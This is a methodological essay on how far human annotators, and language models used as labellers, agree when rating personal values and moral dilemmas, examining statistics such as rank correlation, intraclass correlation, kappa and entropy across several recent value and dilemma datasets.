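| Two readers | 0.201 |
| A reader and the average of the others | 0.260 |
| A reader and GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| A reader and a prediction personalised for them | 0.334 |

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, here on readers' average ratings of the 600 posts, out of 1,000, on which they agreed most. Readers' ratings matched the fine-tuned model's about as well as they matched the average ratings of eight or more other people.

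One person's ratings include slips and personal quirks that an average smooths out. This is why people can agree more with a program that predicts the average than with one another, even if the program is no better at interpreting the posts than they are.

### What rank correlation misses

Epstein and colleagues had reasons for their choice. Schwartz's theory is about which values take priority over others, and ranks also ignore the habit some people have of giving high ratings to everything. But most of the nineteen ratings for a post are 0, and ranks behave strangely when so many are tied. Some invented pairs of ratings show the problem, with every value not mentioned rated 0:

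| Ana | Ben | Rank correlation | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 0 | all 0 | undefined | 0.00 |
| humility 1 | face 1 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| caring 5 | caring 5, three other values 1 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| caring 1 | caring 6 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The two measures rank these pairs in opposite orders. When Ana and Ben both see no values at all, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined, and the researchers dropped such pairs. When each sees a faint hint of a different value, they match on seventeen of nineteen ratings, but their correlation is slightly below zero. In the last row their correlation is perfect, although Ana sees barely any caring in the post and Ben sees a great deal. James warns more generally that two annotators can be perfectly correlated and still differ by a constant amount.

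The researchers acknowledge the first two problems. They call their measure extremely conservative, a lower bound on the real agreement, and advise using it only to compare conditions. However, two other features could make it overstate agreement. The correlation is also undefined when only one reader gives all zeros, so some clear disagreements were presumably excluded. The measure also doesn't correct for how common each value is. Readers gave much higher ratings to caring than to personal security overall, so two people rating entirely different posts would probably still show some positive correlation. Subtracting that correlation from 0.201 would give a better idea of how far readers agreed about each post.

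This also matters for the comparison with the model, because fine-tuning could have raised the correlation partly by teaching GPT-4o which values readers tend to mark regardless of the post.

### The most and least disputed values

Epstein and colleagues also report errors in points on the scale. These are easier to interpret, and two sets of zeros count as agreement. On average, a reader's rating of a value differed by 1.11 points from the mean rating given by the post's other readers. The fine-tuned model's ratings differed from the readers' mean by 0.76 points.

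| Value | Average distance of a reader from the others |
|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 |
| Humility | 1.62 |
| Dependability | 1.51 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.74 |
| Resources (wealth) | 0.69 |
| Dominance | 0.65 |
| Personal security | 0.41 |

These figures have the same weakness as PABAK, because readers can hardly differ on a value that nearly all of them rate 0. In posts that GPT-4o had not selected for personal security, the average rating for that value was only 0.21. Someone who answered 0 every time would almost certainly have come closer to the other readers than the real participants did.

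Readers agreed with GPT-4o more closely on preservation of nature than on humility. They gave preservation of nature an average rating of 3.08 in the posts GPT-4o had selected for it and 0.47 in the rest. For humility, the averages were nearly the same, at 1.43 and 1.35.

Readers sometimes disagree because they notice different parts of a post. One post described an American football player publicly thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One participant saw caring and dependability in it and wrote about thanking those who inspire us, while another saw a story about the player's success. Both readings are plausible, and someone who needed a complete list of the post's values might accept both.

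### Predicting what one person will see

The personalised version adjusted the fine-tuned model's predictions using a person's answers to 25 extra questions. To choose the questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and looked for the main patterns in their disagreements. For each of the 25 strongest patterns, they took the combination of post and value that showed it best. One question was how far a post about "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism.

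Personalisation raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, a much smaller gain than fine-tuning brought. This gain supports the finding from annotator-specific models of the moral foundations tweets that some disagreement depends on who is reading. But the researchers tested the program only on new posts, not on new people. Twenty-five answers on a seven-point scale nearly identify a person, so the program may partly have learned individual participants' habits from their other ratings. It could do worse for a newcomer who had answered only the 25 questions.

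Readers' own values explain some of the differences. For eight of the nineteen values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post: achievement, stimulation, dominance, resources, personal security, societal security, self-direction in thought and self-direction in action. A habit of giving high ratings is an unlikely explanation, because we would expect it to produce this link for all nineteen. The experts who labelled political texts for *ValuesML* showed only weak and unsystematic links between their own values and their labels, perhaps because they had far more training.

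Readers disagreed most about caring, humility and dependability, none of which are among the eight, so their own priorities do little to explain those disagreements. They may differ over what humility means, or how obvious it has to be in a post before they label it.

### Texts, people and inconsistency

Ratings of one value, say loyalty, can vary for three reasons. Some texts express more loyalty than others, and readers broadly recognise the difference. Individual readers also have lasting views about particular texts or about loyalty in general. And the same person may rate a text 2 today and 4 next week.

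The intraclass correlation measures the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the texts. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI-made drawings, defines its simplest form as the expected correlation between two ratings of the same item by different people. This form counts all other variation as error, including differences in how severely people rate. It suits data like Epstein and colleagues', where each post has a different set of readers. Other forms require the same people to rate every item. Some of those leave out differences in severity, which is fine for ranking texts but not for deciding which ones score above 3.

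An intraclass correlation can't separate lasting personal views from inconsistency, since both make readers differ. For that, people have to rate the same texts twice. Suppose two groups of readers have the same intraclass correlation of 0.20, but differ in how well their second ratings match their first:

| | Correlation between two readers | Correlation with own earlier rating | Due to texts | Due to lasting personal views | Due to inconsistency |
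|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled readers | 0.20 | 0.70 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Erratic readers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The settled readers mostly disagree because they see the texts differently, and the erratic ones because they can't decide or aren't paying attention. Psychologists who study first impressions call the part of a rating that people share "shared taste" and the lasting personal part "private taste". In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018), students rated faces for traits such as trustworthiness and dominance. For those two traits, shared and private taste explained similar amounts of the variation in ratings.

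Someone who gives high ratings to everything may have a different view or may just use the scale differently. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of reactions to artworks, describes two indices of private taste, one for each interpretation, and does not strongly favour either. For values, the right interpretation probably depends on whether the person rates every value highly or only one, such as loyalty.

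### The reliability of an average

Researchers often use the average of several ratings instead of any single one. Averages are more reliable because individual differences partly cancel out. If *r* is the intraclass correlation for single ratings and *k* is the number of raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

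With *r* = 0.20, six raters give 6 × 0.20 / (1 + 5 × 0.20) = 0.60, and sixteen give 0.80. *PainterBench* also uses the formula to calculate how many raters a project needs. To reach 0.75, it needs 3(1 − *r*)/*r* raters, rounded up to a whole number, which is 12 when *r* is 0.20.

Epstein and colleagues' figure of 0.201 is based on the order of nineteen values within a post. This formula needs an intraclass correlation, which is based on ratings of one value across posts, so 0.201 can't be used in it, even though it looks like the figure in the example.

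In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the idea on ratings of how similar two words are. In the original data, 13 people rated 353 pairs of words, with a reliability of 0.590 for single ratings and 0.950 for the averages. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two sets agreed at 0.574 and the averages at 0.940, so averaging did improve reliability. They recommend reporting both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the figure for averages describes the data people use. The formula applies only to averages, and they knew of no equivalent for majority votes.

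Average ratings can be highly reliable even when individual raters agree only weakly. In *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics* (Demetriou, Kim and colleagues, 2024), Americans rated ten Schwartz values in 360 songs, with about 27 people per song. The average ratings had a reliability above 0.9 for every value. With 27 raters, an average reaches 0.9 if the reliability of a single rater is only 0.25.

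When the researchers turned each person's ratings of a song into a ranking, they found no consistently ranked value in 62 songs and only one in another 96. Their test was strict, but the rankings also measure something different from the averages. The averages reliably show that one song expresses more hedonism than another, even if listeners disagree about which value matters most in either song. Someone studying a value conflict usually needs to compare the values within one text, so the ranking result is more relevant.

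### Asking the same person twice

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with four kinds of label, including whether a text is offensive. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 200 texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, then labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. If the two rounds were independent, people's inconsistency with themselves (25.8%) would account for about three quarters of the disagreement between people (33.3%). The texts were unusually difficult, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

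Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using both kinds of agreement to work out why annotators disagree about a text. If people repeat their own answers but differ from each other, the text probably divides opinion. If they differ from each other and also change their own answers, the text is probably ambiguous or the labelling is poor. To test this, two experts classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relationship to either kind of agreement. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the test doesn't show whether the scheme works.

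People are less consistent about harder moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Deciding what should prevail differs from identifying which values are present, but the results suggest that repeat ratings are most useful for the sharpest conflicts.

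A changed answer may reflect a change in reasoning rather than a mistake. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. Repeating a choice both within and between sessions helps to distinguish a change of mind from inconsistency. Someone who gives one answer twice on Monday and the other twice on Thursday has probably changed their mind. Removing a few unreliable people is unlikely to make the answers stable, though. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, a study of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, found that the changes did not generally come from a small group of participants.

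Repeat ratings can also mislead if annotators learn between rounds. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were, and two of them later rated 250 of the texts again. The two annotators' new ratings correlated with their own old ones at 0.579 and 0.419, but with each other at 0.678. Their understanding of the scale had apparently become more similar, so learning partly explains why they agreed so little with their earlier ratings.

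An easier check needs no repeat ratings. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had each participant rate 30 emotional scenarios, then split each person's scenarios into two random halves. A person's departures from the consensus in one half correlated at 0.659 with their departures in the other. Epstein and colleagues' participants each rated 30 posts, so the same check could show whether someone who sees more humility than others in fifteen posts also does so in the other fifteen. It would detect lasting habits, but not whether someone would react to a particular post the same way again.

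### Averages that match nobody's view

The formula for averages counts both lasting personal views and carelessness as error. In the example above, averages from sixteen settled readers and from sixteen erratic readers would both have a reliability of 0.80. The average is a good summary of what the erratic readers tend to see, but it may hide a real division among the settled readers.

Demetriou and colleagues' scale ran from −100, for a value that the song's speaker opposes, to +100, for one of supreme importance. If half the listeners hear a song about family customs as sincere and rate tradition at +80, while the other half hear it as mockery and rate it at −80, the average is 0. A song unrelated to tradition would also average 0. Recruiting more listeners would make the averages more precise but would not distinguish the two songs.

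The same can happen with the sick-day request. Half the readers might rate loyalty at 6 because a friend is asking for help, and half at 0 because they think a friend who asks for a lie is owed no loyalty. The average of 3 would make loyalty look moderately important, though none of the readers thinks it is. A chart of the ratings would show the split, and so would a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, or entropy for votes.

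If readers split into the same groups on text after text, researchers can report a separate average for each group. Epstein and colleagues' data suggest that this will often be too simple. With 51 people, there can be at most 50 independent patterns of disagreement, and it took 25 of them to cover 86% of the variation. Readers who split over humility in one post may well divide differently over caring in the next, in which case only the individual ratings show how each person read the posts.

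## Value labels proposed by a model and checked by people

In many recent dilemma datasets, a language model writes the dilemma and names the value behind each option, and people then check a sample of the labels. They either see the model's label and say whether it fits (an acceptance check) or choose a label themselves without seeing the model's (independent labelling). Researchers often describe both results as agreement with humans, but a label passes an acceptance check much more easily than it matches a label people chose independently.

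### Three models vote on each option

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 3,302 dilemmas that each unfold in five steps. In one, you are short of money and find a wallet full of cash. A stranger then demands it, and by the last step a police officer does too. Every step has two options, for 33,020 options in all.

Three other models labelled each option with one of six moral foundations (including liberty) and, separately, with one of ten Schwartz values. A value became the label if at least two models chose it, and people decided when all three differed. Wu and colleagues report around forty such cases. That seems low, because the models gave three different answers for two of the ten options in an example they publish. For another option, two models chose care but the final label is liberty. This may be because the two options in a step must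 have different values, and the other option already had care.

That rule excludes dilemmas in which both options express the same value. It would also distort the labels for the sick-day request. Honesty and loyalty to a friend both count as benevolence on the ten-value list, so one option would need another label, such as conformity.

### Accepting a proposed label

Twelve graduate students checked the labels for 120 dilemmas, 60 labelled with moral foundations and 60 with Schwartz values. Three students checked each dilemma, answering yes or no, and on average they accepted 80.3% of the moral foundations and 83.5% of the Schwartz values.

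These averages don't show whether the students objected to the same labels. Two invented patterns both give an acceptance rate of 80%:

| Pattern of rejections | Accepted | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three students reject the same 20% of labels | 80% | 1.00 |
| A single student rejects each of 60% of labels, and nobody rejects the rest | 80% | −0.25 |

In the first case, the students can recognise bad labels, and a fifth of the labels are bad. In the second, no two students object to the same label.

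The wording also made it easy to accept the proposed label. The instructions were to judge whether a value was the most appropriate of the ten, but the only answer buttons were "aligns with" and "does not align with". In a sample question, you can give your lunch to a hungry stranger, and the proposed label is benevolence. That fits the everyday meaning of the word, although Schwartz's benevolence concerns only people close to you. An annotator choosing freely might well pick universalism, but would have little reason to reject benevolence when it is already proposed.

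Models often mislabel universalism as benevolence. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, 20 models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. The pattern held for texts whose labels two people had independently confirmed. Having three models vote does little to correct a mistake they share, and people asked to accept or reject the proposed label may miss it too.

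People accepted an even larger share of the labels in *Labels have Human Values*, which mapped ValuePrism to Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini rated how important each value was to each entry, from 1 to 5, and every value that scored at least 4 became a label. Ten psychologists then checked 3,000 of these labels, 300 per value, and marked 95% of them correct.

Only one psychologist judged each label, so agreement between them can't be calculated. Each psychologist checked a tenth of the labels for every value, which prevents one lenient judge from inflating the result for a particular value. They accepted labels at similar rates, but they might still have rejected different labels. Giving even 300 of the labels to a second psychologist would have provided an estimate of agreement.

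The psychologists also saw only the values that the model had assigned, so they could not point out any it had missed in an entry, such as security. The 95% is therefore the share of the model's labels that were acceptable, and it does not account for missed values.

Acceptance checks can be more informative if annotators use a scale that separates a central value from a merely defensible one. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) had two annotators rate 290 labels for real posts from r/AmItheAsshole, from 1 (unrelated to the post or contradicted by it) to 5 (central to the main conflict). The average rating was above 4. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was around 0.70, so the annotators broadly agreed on which labels were weaker. However, both could see the proposed label, which may have influenced their ratings.

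### Choosing a value without seeing the model's label

The 1,000 Russian texts in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* came from existing collections, mostly of messages on sensitive topics or messages considered inappropriate. Two models labelled 43,165 candidates and agreed on the main value of 14,516 (34%). For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring texts on which the models agreed. Two of the twelve annotators then chose one value for each text without seeing the models' label. The published percentages imply the following counts:

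| The two people's choices | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the models' value | 611 |
| Only one chose the models' value | 339 |
| Both chose the same other value | 13 |
| They chose two different values, neither of them the models' | 37 |

At least one person chose the models' value for 950 texts (95.0%), and both did for 611 (61.1%). A single person matched the models 78.1% of the time. If two people each match on 78.1% of texts, independently of each other, we would expect at least one match on 95% and two on 61%, almost exactly the reported figures. With more annotators, the gap would widen even if nobody became any better or worse at the task:

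| People per text | At least one matches the models | All match the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 95% | 61% |
| 3 | 99% | 48% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 29% |

The 78.1% figure is the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on the number of annotators. Asking annotators only whether they accepted the same labels would probably have given a higher figure, since some who preferred another value would still have accepted the models' choice.

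People agreed with each other on 62.4% of texts (kappa 0.582), less often than they agreed with the models. The researchers had selected texts on which two models agreed, while each human label was one person's reading, so the difference doesn't mean that the models understood the texts better.

Forcing annotators to choose one value can also make them seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a conflict between values, as the dominant-value rule can for political texts. Suppose two annotators both think that taking the car keys from a father with failing eyesight involves security and self-direction equally. If each picks one of the two at random, their labels will match only half the time.

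It is hard to tell how many mismatches arose this way, because the annotators couldn't name a second value. Evenly balanced texts are probably not the main cause. If 56% of the texts had one obvious value and people chose at random between two values for the rest, a single person would match the models on 78% of texts, but at least one of two people would match on 89%, below the observed 95%. The researchers had selected for clear examples, so balanced texts may be more common elsewhere.

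Asking for a second choice would help. The models in the study ranked three values for each text. Their first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and one of the three matched it 89.2% of the time. Another option is to ask people whether a text is ambiguous. For *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), three annotators chose a moral foundation for each of 229 acts without seeing the existing labels, and answered a separate yes-or-no question about ambiguity. The researchers could then report agreement separately for acts that nobody called ambiguous.

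### Grading how well two values fit a conflict

A model can also work from an expert's description of a conflict. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 200 everyday dilemmas for which experts had described what good reasoning should consider. One description mentions a tension between obligations to housemates (refilling a shared filter) and to work (being on time). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each assigned a Schwartz value to both sides of every dilemma. They also graded how well the values fit, as high if someone reading the description would name those two values, medium if the values were defensible but partial, and low if they were forced.

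The researchers wanted dilemmas between opposed values, such as concern for others against personal success, or independence against security. They applied these requirements in turn:

| Requirement | Dilemmas left |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Both models see the same kind of opposition | 39 |
| Both name the same two values | 37 |
| Both grade the fit as high | 25 |
| Both consider it an everyday situation on which reasonable people could disagree | 18 |

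Both models named the same values for 37 dilemmas, but for 12 of these, at least one model graded the fit below high. A yes-or-no check might have accepted all 37.

For 172 dilemmas, the models agreed on whether the values were opposed and, if so, in what way (kappa = 0.67). In 133 of those, both models labelled the values as not opposed. The counts imply that in each of the 28 dilemmas where they disagreed, only one model labelled the values as opposed.

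Most of the dilemmas involved values closer together on Schwartz's circle, most often benevolence and security, for example when caring for one person threatens a family's stability. A dataset restricted to opposed values would leave out most of these everyday conflicts. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but needed clear contrasts for an experiment on how people choose between AI advisors.

For that experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote replies that each recommended an option on the basis of one value. Forty-two people then judged which of the dilemma's two values a reply emphasised, without knowing the intended answer. The paper reports that they were right 94% of the time, but it also gives 92% and 88% for the two types of reply. Those two figures cannot average to 94%. Even 88% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the replies expressed the intended values, but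 the task was much easier than choosing from a full list of values.

People had more trouble telling apart two replies that recommended the same option for different reasons. They rated the difference at 3.02 out of 5 on average, while a model acting as judge gave at least 4 to every such pair in the eight dilemmas chosen for the experiment. The model's ratings alone would have overstated how distinct the reasons were to readers.

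### The influence of a visible label

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects annotation. In their experiment, 410 crowd workers assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to quotes from community conversations. Only some of them saw labels suggested by a model.

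Workers often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed how often they used each label. The models scored significantly higher against the resulting labels than against labels from unaided workers. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose because the human labels had moved closer to those answers.

The suggestions didn't save time either. For the main set of quotes, workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions helped. Most groups that saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers. They failed basic comprehension questions about as often as the unaided workers, so carelessness doesn't obviously explain the change in labels.

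The experiment concerned themes rather than moral values, and workers could still choose any label. Asking people only to accept or reject a proposed label could anchor them more strongly because it doesn't prompt them to think of alternatives, but the researchers did not test this.

### Dilemmas written to express a value

Model-written dilemmas may also be unusually easy to label. In the first step of the wallet dilemma, you must choose whether to prioritise "honesty and fairness" or your immediate financial needs, so an annotator hardly has to work out which values are at stake. Wu and colleagues had asked GPT-4o for a conflict with a clear tension between two values.

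*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 dilemmas in Chinese. Models wrote scenarios for each of 158 value concepts, so the label was chosen before the text was written. Two annotators judged whether each dilemma was "qualified", partly by whether its connection to the value was clear. Experts settled disagreements, and the project discarded dilemmas that failed. This is sensible quality control, but it removes the texts that would be hardest to label.

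People then added complications to make the dilemmas more realistic. One dilemma is about a pesticide dealer who wants to switch to greener products after residues have polluted local rivers. In the revised version, the dealer's father calls this a betrayal of family tradition, and competitors threaten a boycott. The label is still "environmental safety", so it doesn't record the conflict with tradition or the family's livelihood.

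People describing their own conflicts are less likely than a model to spell out the values involved, and they may leave out facts that make them look bad, so we expect annotators to agree less about real accounts. The low kappas for moral foundations in tweets fit this, but those annotators also used different categories and a different answer format. In a fair test, the same people would label real and model-written dilemmas using the same list of values.

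### Scale, cost and consistency

Using models to propose labels saves time and money. If three people labelled all of Wu and colleagues' options under both theories, they would make about 198,000 decisions, which would take 1,100 hours at 20 seconds each. Having people check a tenth of ValuePrism cost more than four times as much as generating the whole dataset. Many projects of this size would be impossible without model labels. Labels from people are often unreliable too.

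A model can also apply the same instructions to every text, which helps researchers compare thousands of texts. But different models may disagree. The models tested by Becker and colleagues agreed with one another about as much as people did when judging whether passages moralised, while the experts agreed most. Asking models to explain their answers increased their agreement but did not make them more accurate overall. A consistent model can also repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset. If it regularly labels universalism as benevolence, adding more texts will not correct the error.

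Researchers can combine the two kinds of check if the independent labelling comes first. For example, two people could label the same 200 dilemmas, choosing from the full list of values and adding a second value where they see one. They could then look at the model's labels and say whether each is acceptable. The independent labels would show how often people agree with the model and with each other. The later answers would suggest which mismatches are reasonable alternatives and which are mistakes, although people may be too willing to accept a label once they have seen it.

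## Agreement on whether values conflict and which should prevail

Several projects from 2026 asked people directly how sharply the values in a dilemma conflict, or what someone should do.

### Rating how sharply two values conflict

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models behave when playing a role whose values clash with ordinary morality. GPT-4o wrote 7,957 scenarios, each with a pair of opposed values and three dilemmas (easy, medium and hard). In one scenario, a community leader can treat all residents fairly or give in to an influential resident who could advance her career.

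Four volunteers separately rated the conflict in every group as significant (2), moderate (1) or non-significant (0). The guide told them to consider whether the values were opposed and whether choosing one option necessarily sacrificed the other value, and to leave out their own moral preferences.

A group passed only if all four raters gave it the highest rating, and 5,429 of the 7,957 groups (68%) did. A fifth person decided the other 2,528 alone, so we can't tell whether someone else would have made the same decisions. Lai and colleagues describe the check as a way to remove ambiguous conflicts. But the final dataset has 23,871 dilemmas, three for each of the 7,957 groups, so the fifth person apparently removed none.

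As in other acceptance checks of model-written dilemmas, the volunteers could see the opposed values while rating, which makes it easy to give a high rating.

People can see a sharp conflict between values and still agree on which should prevail. The community leader's role calls for putting personal gain above the community, and all four volunteers could rate that conflict as significant yet agree that she should be fair. Personal gain is hardly a moral reason, so she faces more of a temptation than a dilemma. Conversely, the sick-day request involves only a mild conflict if you can tell the employer to ask your friend directly, but people might still disagree about whether a good friend would do that.

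### Correlation is not agreement

Lai and colleagues report correlations between pairs of volunteers, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, and call this moderate agreement. However, correlation measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together, not whether they match. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the conflict in three dilemmas:

| | First dilemma | Second dilemma | Third dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
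| **Ana** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Their correlation is 1, but they never give the same rating, and Cohen's kappa is −0.29. Under the unanimity rule, all three dilemmas would go to the fifth person, because Ana never gives a 2.

If two people's ratings are positively correlated, a weighted kappa that penalises squared differences can't exceed that correlation, and equals it only if both sets of ratings have the same average and spread. For Ana and Ben, this kappa is 0.31. Given the volunteers' correlations, their weighted kappas were at most 0.59 to 0.72, and lower if some volunteers were stricter than others.

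In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models rate Reddit comments from 1 to 4 for how certain they sounded, and compared the ratings with people's. With instructions alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the human ratings but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.10. When the researchers added examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, both figures rose to 0.81.

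The four RoleCDE volunteers also judged whether each group of dilemmas was valid, meaning coherent and with two workable options. They unanimously accepted 92% of the groups, a higher share than for the conflict ratings, but the correlations between their judgments were lower, at 0.53 to 0.58. For yes-or-no answers, correlation equals Cohen's kappa if both people say yes equally often, so the prevalence paradox affects it in the same way.

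Matching totals are even weaker evidence that annotators agree. Three volunteers sorted 1,000 AI responses by whether the model had followed its role or ordinary morality, and whether it had weighed the other side. The volunteers and GPT-4o each put 53% to 54% of the responses in the largest category, and their other categories were also similar in size. Lai and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4o's labels are reliable, but two people labelling at random in those proportions would produce almost the same totals and match on only about 43% of responses.

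### What benefits someone and what is right

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) asked the same annotators a factual question and a moral question about each dilemma. The dilemmas came from DailyDilemmas, a 2025 collection of everyday dilemmas for studying which values language models prefer. Each one ends in a choice between two actions. The researchers adapted 100 of them to remove clues about people's gender and race, because they wanted to test whether models treat people differently when their gender and race are stated outright or have to be inferred.

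In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students. The teacher can stay silent or report it. Three annotators answered four questions about each dilemma, here about the friend. The last column follows from the published agreement between pairs:

| Question | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss's kappa | Dilemmas on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 | 94 |
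| Is that person's role good, bad or neutral? | 83–89% | 0.71 | at least 79 |
| Which option should the teacher choose, judging from the dilemma alone? | 65–68% | 0.32 | 49 |
| Which option, after reading the consequences? | 66–69% | 0.36 | 52 |

The annotators nearly always agreed on questions like whether silence is better for the friend, which it is regardless of what the teacher ought to do. They disagreed on about half of the verdicts. Shafiei and colleagues call the agreement on verdicts moderate, but it is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

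The contrast between the benefit question and the verdicts is informative because the same people answered both about the same dilemmas, choosing between the same two options. Chance agreement was about 50% for each, so prevalence does not explain the difference in kappa. Annotators who had skimmed the texts or misunderstood the situations would have done badly on the benefit question too.

However, this doesn't show that the annotators agreed on the values at stake, because nobody labelled those. It is much easier to see that silence helps the friend than to decide whether loyalty is a reason to stay silent. The annotators may also have imagined different details that mattered only for the verdict, such as how severe the bullying was.

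Reading the consequences raised the number of unanimous verdicts only from 49 to 52. This suggests that uncertainty about the consequences was not the main cause of disagreement, but the test was weak. The consequences were in the same spreadsheet row as the dilemma, so annotators could have seen them before giving their first verdict. They may also have wanted to keep their second verdict consistent with the first.

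The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. A "right decision" in this data therefore often means that two people outvoted one.

### Five votes on each dilemma

*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) collected more votes per dilemma from a much larger group. Pancasila is Indonesia's national ideology, with five principles: religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. GPT-4o turned Indonesian news stories from 2024 into questions with four possible answers, none of which counts as correct. Two native speakers checked the questions, leaving 1,834. The researchers then recruited 185 Indonesians and had five people from this group answer each question.

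Five people form ten pairs, of which six agree if the votes split 4–1 and four if they split 3–2.

Entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread. Each answer's share of the votes is multiplied by the logarithm of that share, and entropy is the sum of these products with the sign changed. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, 1 if two answers receive half the votes each, and 2 if four answers receive a quarter each.

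Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions of answers. It is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. Two people who each give one answer both have an entropy of 0. If they choose the same answer, the divergence is 0. If they choose different ones, their average is an even split, and the divergence is 1 in base 2 or 0.693 with natural logarithms. Averaged over all pairs, it is simply 0.693 times the share of pairs that disagree:

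| Votes | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (base 2) | Average divergence (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4–1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3–2 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.3 | 1.37 | 0.49 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.62 |

The figures in Supryadi and colleagues fit this calculation. The last column below converts the divergences back into pairwise agreement:

| Principle | Questions | Fleiss's kappa | Average divergence | Implied pairwise agreement |
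|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 92 | 0.189 | 0.416 | 40% |
| Humanity | 430 | 0.194 | 0.413 | 40% |
| Unity | 290 | 0.168 | 0.429 | 38% |
| Democracy | 552 | 0.187 | 0.417 | 40% |
| Social justice | 470 | 0.191 | 0.413 | 40% |

If the calculation is right, the divergence, like PABAK, provides no information beyond observed agreement. The kappas support the calculation because, combined with these agreement rates, they imply a chance agreement of about 26%, close to the 25% expected with four equally common answers.

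Supryadi and colleagues infer from the figures for unity that dilemmas involving it are especially complex. But a gap of two percentage points over 290 questions could easily be due to chance. And because GPT-4o assigned each question to a principle, the kappas measure how far people agreed on what to do, not whether they saw unity as the value at stake.

The answer format also makes the disagreement harder to interpret. Most questions offered four ways of handling a conflict, such as enforcing a rule, giving way, avoiding the issue or looking for a solution that suits everyone. In the sick-day request, two people who both put honesty first might choose differently, with one refusing outright and the other persuading the friend to call the employer and explain.

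On average, 61.6% of the five participants chose the most popular answer, only 12 percentage points more than the 49.6% expected if five people chose among four answers at random. The chance level is this high because the group is small. With 100 people choosing at random, it would be only about 30%.

The 61.6% figure is also a misleading standard for AI models. Supryadi and colleagues scored each model by the share of participants who had chosen the same answer, so a model could score at most 61.6%, and only by choosing the most popular answer every time. Two participants chose the same answer only about 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 51.5%, so it agreed with participants more often than they agreed with each other, yet Supryadi and colleagues conclude that even the best models are substantially misaligned with Indonesian preferences.

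### A divided public and unsure individuals

An even split can arise because half the people firmly favour each side or because everyone is unsure. The votes and their entropy would be the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues collected data that help to distinguish the two.

The researchers took 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, with 54,827 verdicts from commenters on whether the poster was at fault. They chose 105 of the dilemmas because the less common verdict had 30% to 50% of the votes, so commenters disagree far more in this sample than on the forum as a whole. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether each commenter sounded certain.

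In one post, someone had called a friend fat after the friend called them a twig. Commenters split 54–46, with the majority blaming the poster. Only 39% of the majority's comments sounded certain, compared with 90% of the minority's.

Comments don't perfectly reflect what people privately think. Some commenters write emphatically for effect, and people who can't decide may not comment. Commenters can also read earlier verdicts, so their votes are not independent.

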